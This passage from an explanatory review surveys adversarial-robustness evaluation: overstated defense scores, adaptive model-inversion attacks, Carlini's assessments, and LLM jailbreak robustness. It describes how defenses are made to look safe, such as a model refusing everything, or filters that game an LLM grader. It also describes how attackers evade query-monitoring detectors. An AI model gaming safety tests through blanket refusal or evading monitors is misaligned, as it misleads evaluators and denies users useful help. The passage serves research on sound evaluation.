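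| Dummy classes (2024) | The designers, using AutoAttack | Yes | A loss that covers both outputs of a class | About two years | About 30% to 40% on CIFAR-10 |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training (2017) | The designers, then outside contestants | Not once the contest had started | Stronger attacks | Three years | 44%, down from 47% |
| Record model (2024) | RobustBench, using AutoAttack | Yes | No error found so far | – | 73.71% within the 8/255 limit |

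Wherever a score was badly overstated, the attack had searched poorly for adversarial examples against that particular defense, and nobody had adapted it well enough before publication. Designers could tune all of these defenses to the attack, but they could do the same with the 2024 record model, so access to the test doesn't explain the errors by itself.

Who chose the attack mattered less. Most of the designers in the 2020 study had written attacks on their own defenses and still missed the weaknesses. RobustBench's organizers had no stake in MeanSparse, but AutoAttack still overestimated the defense's robustness.

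Corrections did not come faster over the years, but the common test made errors smaller within the ranking, where the largest known error on CIFAR-10 is 11 points. DiffPure, dummy classes and "Ensemble everything everywhere" were not in the ranking, and their published scores were about 20 to 50 points too high.

### Inflated scores and narrow scores

Most of these scores were inflated, and a better attack at the same limit lowered them.

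Mądry and colleagues' score and the 2024 record seem nearly right, but they have a different weakness in that they measure a narrow task. The 2023 record model, for example, scored only about half as high under attacks it had not trained against. A better attack can correct an inflated score, but even a perfect attack within the 8/255 limit would not measure robustness to fog or shifted colors.

Inflated scores stayed hidden until someone attacked the defense, but designers stated the score's narrow scope in their papers. Gilmer and colleagues questioned the relevance of that scope in 2018, before most of the rise in the score. If people made a mistake about the scope, it was expecting more from the score than it measured.

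How much each problem matters depends on who is using the score. MeanSparse's false gain of 1.6 points could mislead a researcher choosing between training methods, but it would hardly matter to a company deciding whether to rely on a classifier. The company has more reason to worry about attackers who ignore the limit.

### Inflated scores in privacy research

Privacy researchers have recently run into the same problem with model inversion attacks, in which someone with access to a trained face classifier uses an image generator to reconstruct the faces in its training photographs. Researchers measure the leak as the share of reconstructed faces that a separate classifier recognizes as the right person. A weak attack recovers few faces, which makes the defense being tested look effective.

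Designers often tested their defenses with one published attack and its original settings, even when the defense changed the gradients that the attack followed. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, left the defended networks alone and made two simple changes to the attack. They replaced its loss function and made its initial learning rate ten times as high. These are some of their results on FaceScrub, a collection of face photographs:

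| Network | Faces recognized, standard attack | Faces recognized, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| No defense | 82.3% | 96.9% |

Trap-MID seemed to halve the leak, but most of that benefit disappeared under the adapted attack. NegLS and TL-DMI kept some of their benefit. Across two face collections and 13 networks of one design, adapting the attack increased the leak in 25 of 26 cases.

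The evaluator caused a second error. For one adversarially trained network, the usual evaluator recognized 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, while an adversarially trained evaluator recognized 90.1% of the same images. RobustBench doesn't have this problem because every test image comes with a correct label.

With both errors reduced, Smith and colleagues found that networks more robust to adversarial examples generally leaked more, so raising robust accuracy may reduce privacy. RobustBench had found no strong link, but it tested for a different kind of leak, whether an attacker could tell that a picture was in the training set. The new result covers only face classifiers, and nobody seems to have repeated it yet.

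### Carlini's measures of progress

In his 2019 keynote, Carlini asked whether research on defenses had made any progress. He went through the defenses from six conferences held from 2016 to 2018. He marked those from four conferences as broken, those from ICLR 2018 as mostly broken, and some from NeurIPS 2018 as broken. For comparison, he showed how much computer-generated images had improved in only three years.

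He suggested measuring progress by how much researchers had learned instead of how much robustness they had gained. His list of lessons included gradient masking in 2016, better attack losses and the transfer of adversarial examples in 2017, and obfuscated gradients in 2018, with question marks for 2019.

By this measure, attackers did better than designers. Tramèr and colleagues needed almost no new techniques to break thirteen defenses in 2020, so the earlier lessons were useful. But designers kept making mistakes that others had already explained. Extreme logits weakened attacks on defensive distillation in 2016 and on Pang and colleagues' target-point defense in 2020. Misleading gradients appeared again in the neural ODE defense in 2021 and in DiffPure in 2022.

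The amount of robustness gained also looked much better after Carmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 record of 2019.

Three years later, Carlini's *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* listed three things this research might improve: general robustness, robustness against worst-case attacks and robustness against practical attacks. Carlini wrote "we still have a chance!" next to practical attacks.

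He complained that researchers kept publishing defenses that undergraduates could break, whereas the encryption standard AES had been "basically perfect" within six years. Still, he thought there had obviously been some progress. Researchers now knew how to evaluate a defense correctly if they tried hard, and certified robustness on ImageNet had surprised him.

The comparison with encryption is a little unfair. Someone attacking AES doesn't have the secret key, while a white-box attacker knows every weight in the network. Success is also defined precisely for a cipher, but for a classifier it depends on matching people's judgments of what a picture shows.

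The CIFAR-10 work has advanced worst-case robustness more than the other two goals, but only for changes to a picture within one small limit. Even within that limit, the record model fails on 26% of pictures, and an attacker who can choose which picture to alter needs only one of them. General robustness improved less, and adversarial training made some networks much worse at classifying foggy pictures.

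There is little evidence of progress against practical attacks. Carlini wrote in the abstract of a 2024 lecture, *Making Adversarial ML Practical*, that a decade of work had had "little practical impact" and that the largest models did not use adversarial training. The recent attacks on commercial vision-language models may give companies a reason to reconsider.

### From a toy problem to language models

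In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini offered his field as "a cautionary tale" to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Willison (2024) quotes him as saying that image classification had a very simple objective, yet researchers had written over 9,000 papers and still found effective defenses very hard to find.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, develop this argument. Carlini and Tramèr are among the authors, who retitled the paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* for ICML 2026. They call robustness to small pixel changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved, and argue that the equivalent problems for large language models (LLMs) are harder in several ways:

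| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | A wrong label | A "harmful" answer, which has no formal definition |
| What the attacker may change | Each pixel, within a limit | Any text, and in some studies the model itself |
| How to find the worst case | Follow the gradient | No reliable automatic method |
| How to score the result | Compare it with the correct label | Ask people or another language model |
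| Can others repeat the test? | Yes, if the designers publish the weights | Often not, because companies change their models without notice |

Using a language model to score answers creates a new way to tune to a test. A defense that filters answers with a similar model can score almost perfectly while letting through every harmful answer that the scoring model misses. Designers can also make a model look safe by having it refuse everything, so a test has to measure usefulness too, and people disagree about what is useful.

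Rando and colleagues also wrote that people still found stronger attacks on language models than automated methods did. That may be changing, since the AI agents in *Claudini* have improved on existing automated attacks.

One objection they consider is that the problems only look harder because researchers have stopped simplifying them and now study real security. Another is that newer language models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little improvement in the worst case. Image classifiers show why the distinction matters, since they handle random noise far better than an attack.

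Whether 30 points in seven years is slow is partly a matter of taste, but the CIFAR-10 record supports their point about clear definitions. Because the limit, the pictures and the labels were fixed, Pang and colleagues could trace almost 6 points to weight decay. Isolating such an effect would be very hard if researchers disagreed about which answers were failures.

For scientific work, Rando and colleagues recommend small, formally defined problems. For practical security, they think even a loosely defined attack can be worth publishing if the harm is clear. They want each paper to state which purpose it serves. These recommendations would not prevent scores from covering only a narrow range of attacks. The limit on pixel changes that made progress on CIFAR-10 measurable also excluded most of what a real attacker might do.

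Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) blame the wasted effort on researchers who optimized target metrics without rigorous, standardized evaluation. Their account fits the defenses published before 2020 well but the later ones less well, because researchers kept optimizing the same metric after RobustBench standardized the test, and the record rose by another 8 points. Optimizing the score did more harm when the designers of a defense could also choose the attack used to test it.

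### Have defenses stalled?

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) write that the development of defenses "has stalled". They blame the usual threat models, which they think give attackers too much freedom and defenders too little. At two major security conferences in 2023, they counted 21 papers on attacks of this kind and only 4 on defenses against them.

Eykholt and colleagues give the example of an attack on software that detects improper access to patient records. The imagined attacker is a doctor or nurse with full access to the detection model. Even in the version where the attacker knows only part of the access log, that part must include about 24,700 entries. They estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day for seven days would observe 140 entries.

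They propose protecting the whole system, for instance by watching for the long series of similar queries that an attack produces. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a detector that compares each query with the previous 50. Without the detector, PGD succeeded in all 100 trials on both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network. With it, PGD escaped detection long enough to fool the ordinary network in 41 trials and the adversarially trained one in only 7. The detector raised no false alarms on more than 130,000 ordinary pictures and voice recordings.

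Adversarial training helped here by giving the detector more time to detect the attack. PGD needed about 21 queries on the adversarially trained network, compared with 7 on the ordinary one. So moderate robust accuracy may be more useful as part of a defended system than alone.

An attacker who has the weights can evade monitoring, however, by running PGD on his own computer and sending only the finished image. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also train a substitute model and attack that, and that the detector almost always fails if he sends enough unrelated pictures between the attack's queries. Carlini presented a similar defense of his own in the 2022 talk and then said he didn't believe it worked.

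It is fair to say that the variety of successful methods has "stalled," since adversarial training still produces all the top scores on CIFAR-10. But those scores rose by 30 points through the "additional training" that Eykholt and colleagues mention as the one exception.

They also argue that reviewers have become too suspicious of new defenses, and cite a paper that ICLR rejected in 2020 after a reviewer called it a clever form of gradient masking. But the other cases give reviewers good reason to be suspicious. All thirteen defenses in the 2020 study had passed review at leading conferences.

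### What a common test can identify

Croce and colleagues, who organize RobustBench, are more optimistic. They argue that a standard test with clear limits shows which ideas for training robust models work best. When they wrote, more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples already existed, and readers often couldn't tell which defenses improved robustness and which only made the usual attacks fail.

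The ranking did solve much of that problem, because it separated adversarial training from defenses that were hardly better than none.

A ranking compares finished models, each of which combines many design and training choices. Most of TRADES's lead over Mądry and colleagues' model, for example, came from something other than its new loss function. Croce and colleagues listed each model's architecture and marked the use of additional data, but their ranking had no column for weight decay or early stopping. Researchers needed controlled experiments to find out why one model beat another.

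### Does robust accuracy measure safety or general ability?

A safety score can also mislead if it rises whenever models become more capable. A company could then train a larger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing* by comparing models' rankings on safety tests with their rankings on general ability. For image classifiers, they measured general ability by accuracy on ImageNet.

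Across 63 adversarially trained ImageNet models, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD attacks was −41.8%, so the more accurate models tended to be less robust. For ImageNet-A, a fixed set of natural photographs that are hard to classify, the correlation with clean accuracy was 97.9%. Similarly, language models' scores on fixed sets of difficult text rose with general ability, while their resistance to attacks meant to draw out harmful answers did not.

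An ordinary network scores close to 0% under a strong attack, however accurate it is without one. Gains in general ability are therefore harder to pass off as safety gains using robust accuracy than using about half of the tests in the study, which mostly tracked general ability.

The correlation depends heavily on which models are compared. The seven CIFAR-10 models in the earlier table of records rank in the same order by clean and robust accuracy, so the correlation is 100%. Adding one undefended network, with higher clean accuracy than any of them and no robustness, lowers the correlation to 33%. The negative figure for ImageNet may also partly reflect which models were included. If some of the 63 models were trained against larger changes than others, they would probably be more robust and less accurate on ordinary pictures.

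Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with general ability does not make a safety test good. Defensive distillation, for example, made the original attack fail almost completely on digits and barely changed clean accuracy, so by this standard it looked like pure safety progress. But the attack was too weak, and comparing safety scores with general ability can't reveal that.

They also recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that larger models alone won't solve. Adversarial robustness is still one of these. More computation raises the scores of adversarially trained networks, but only slowly.
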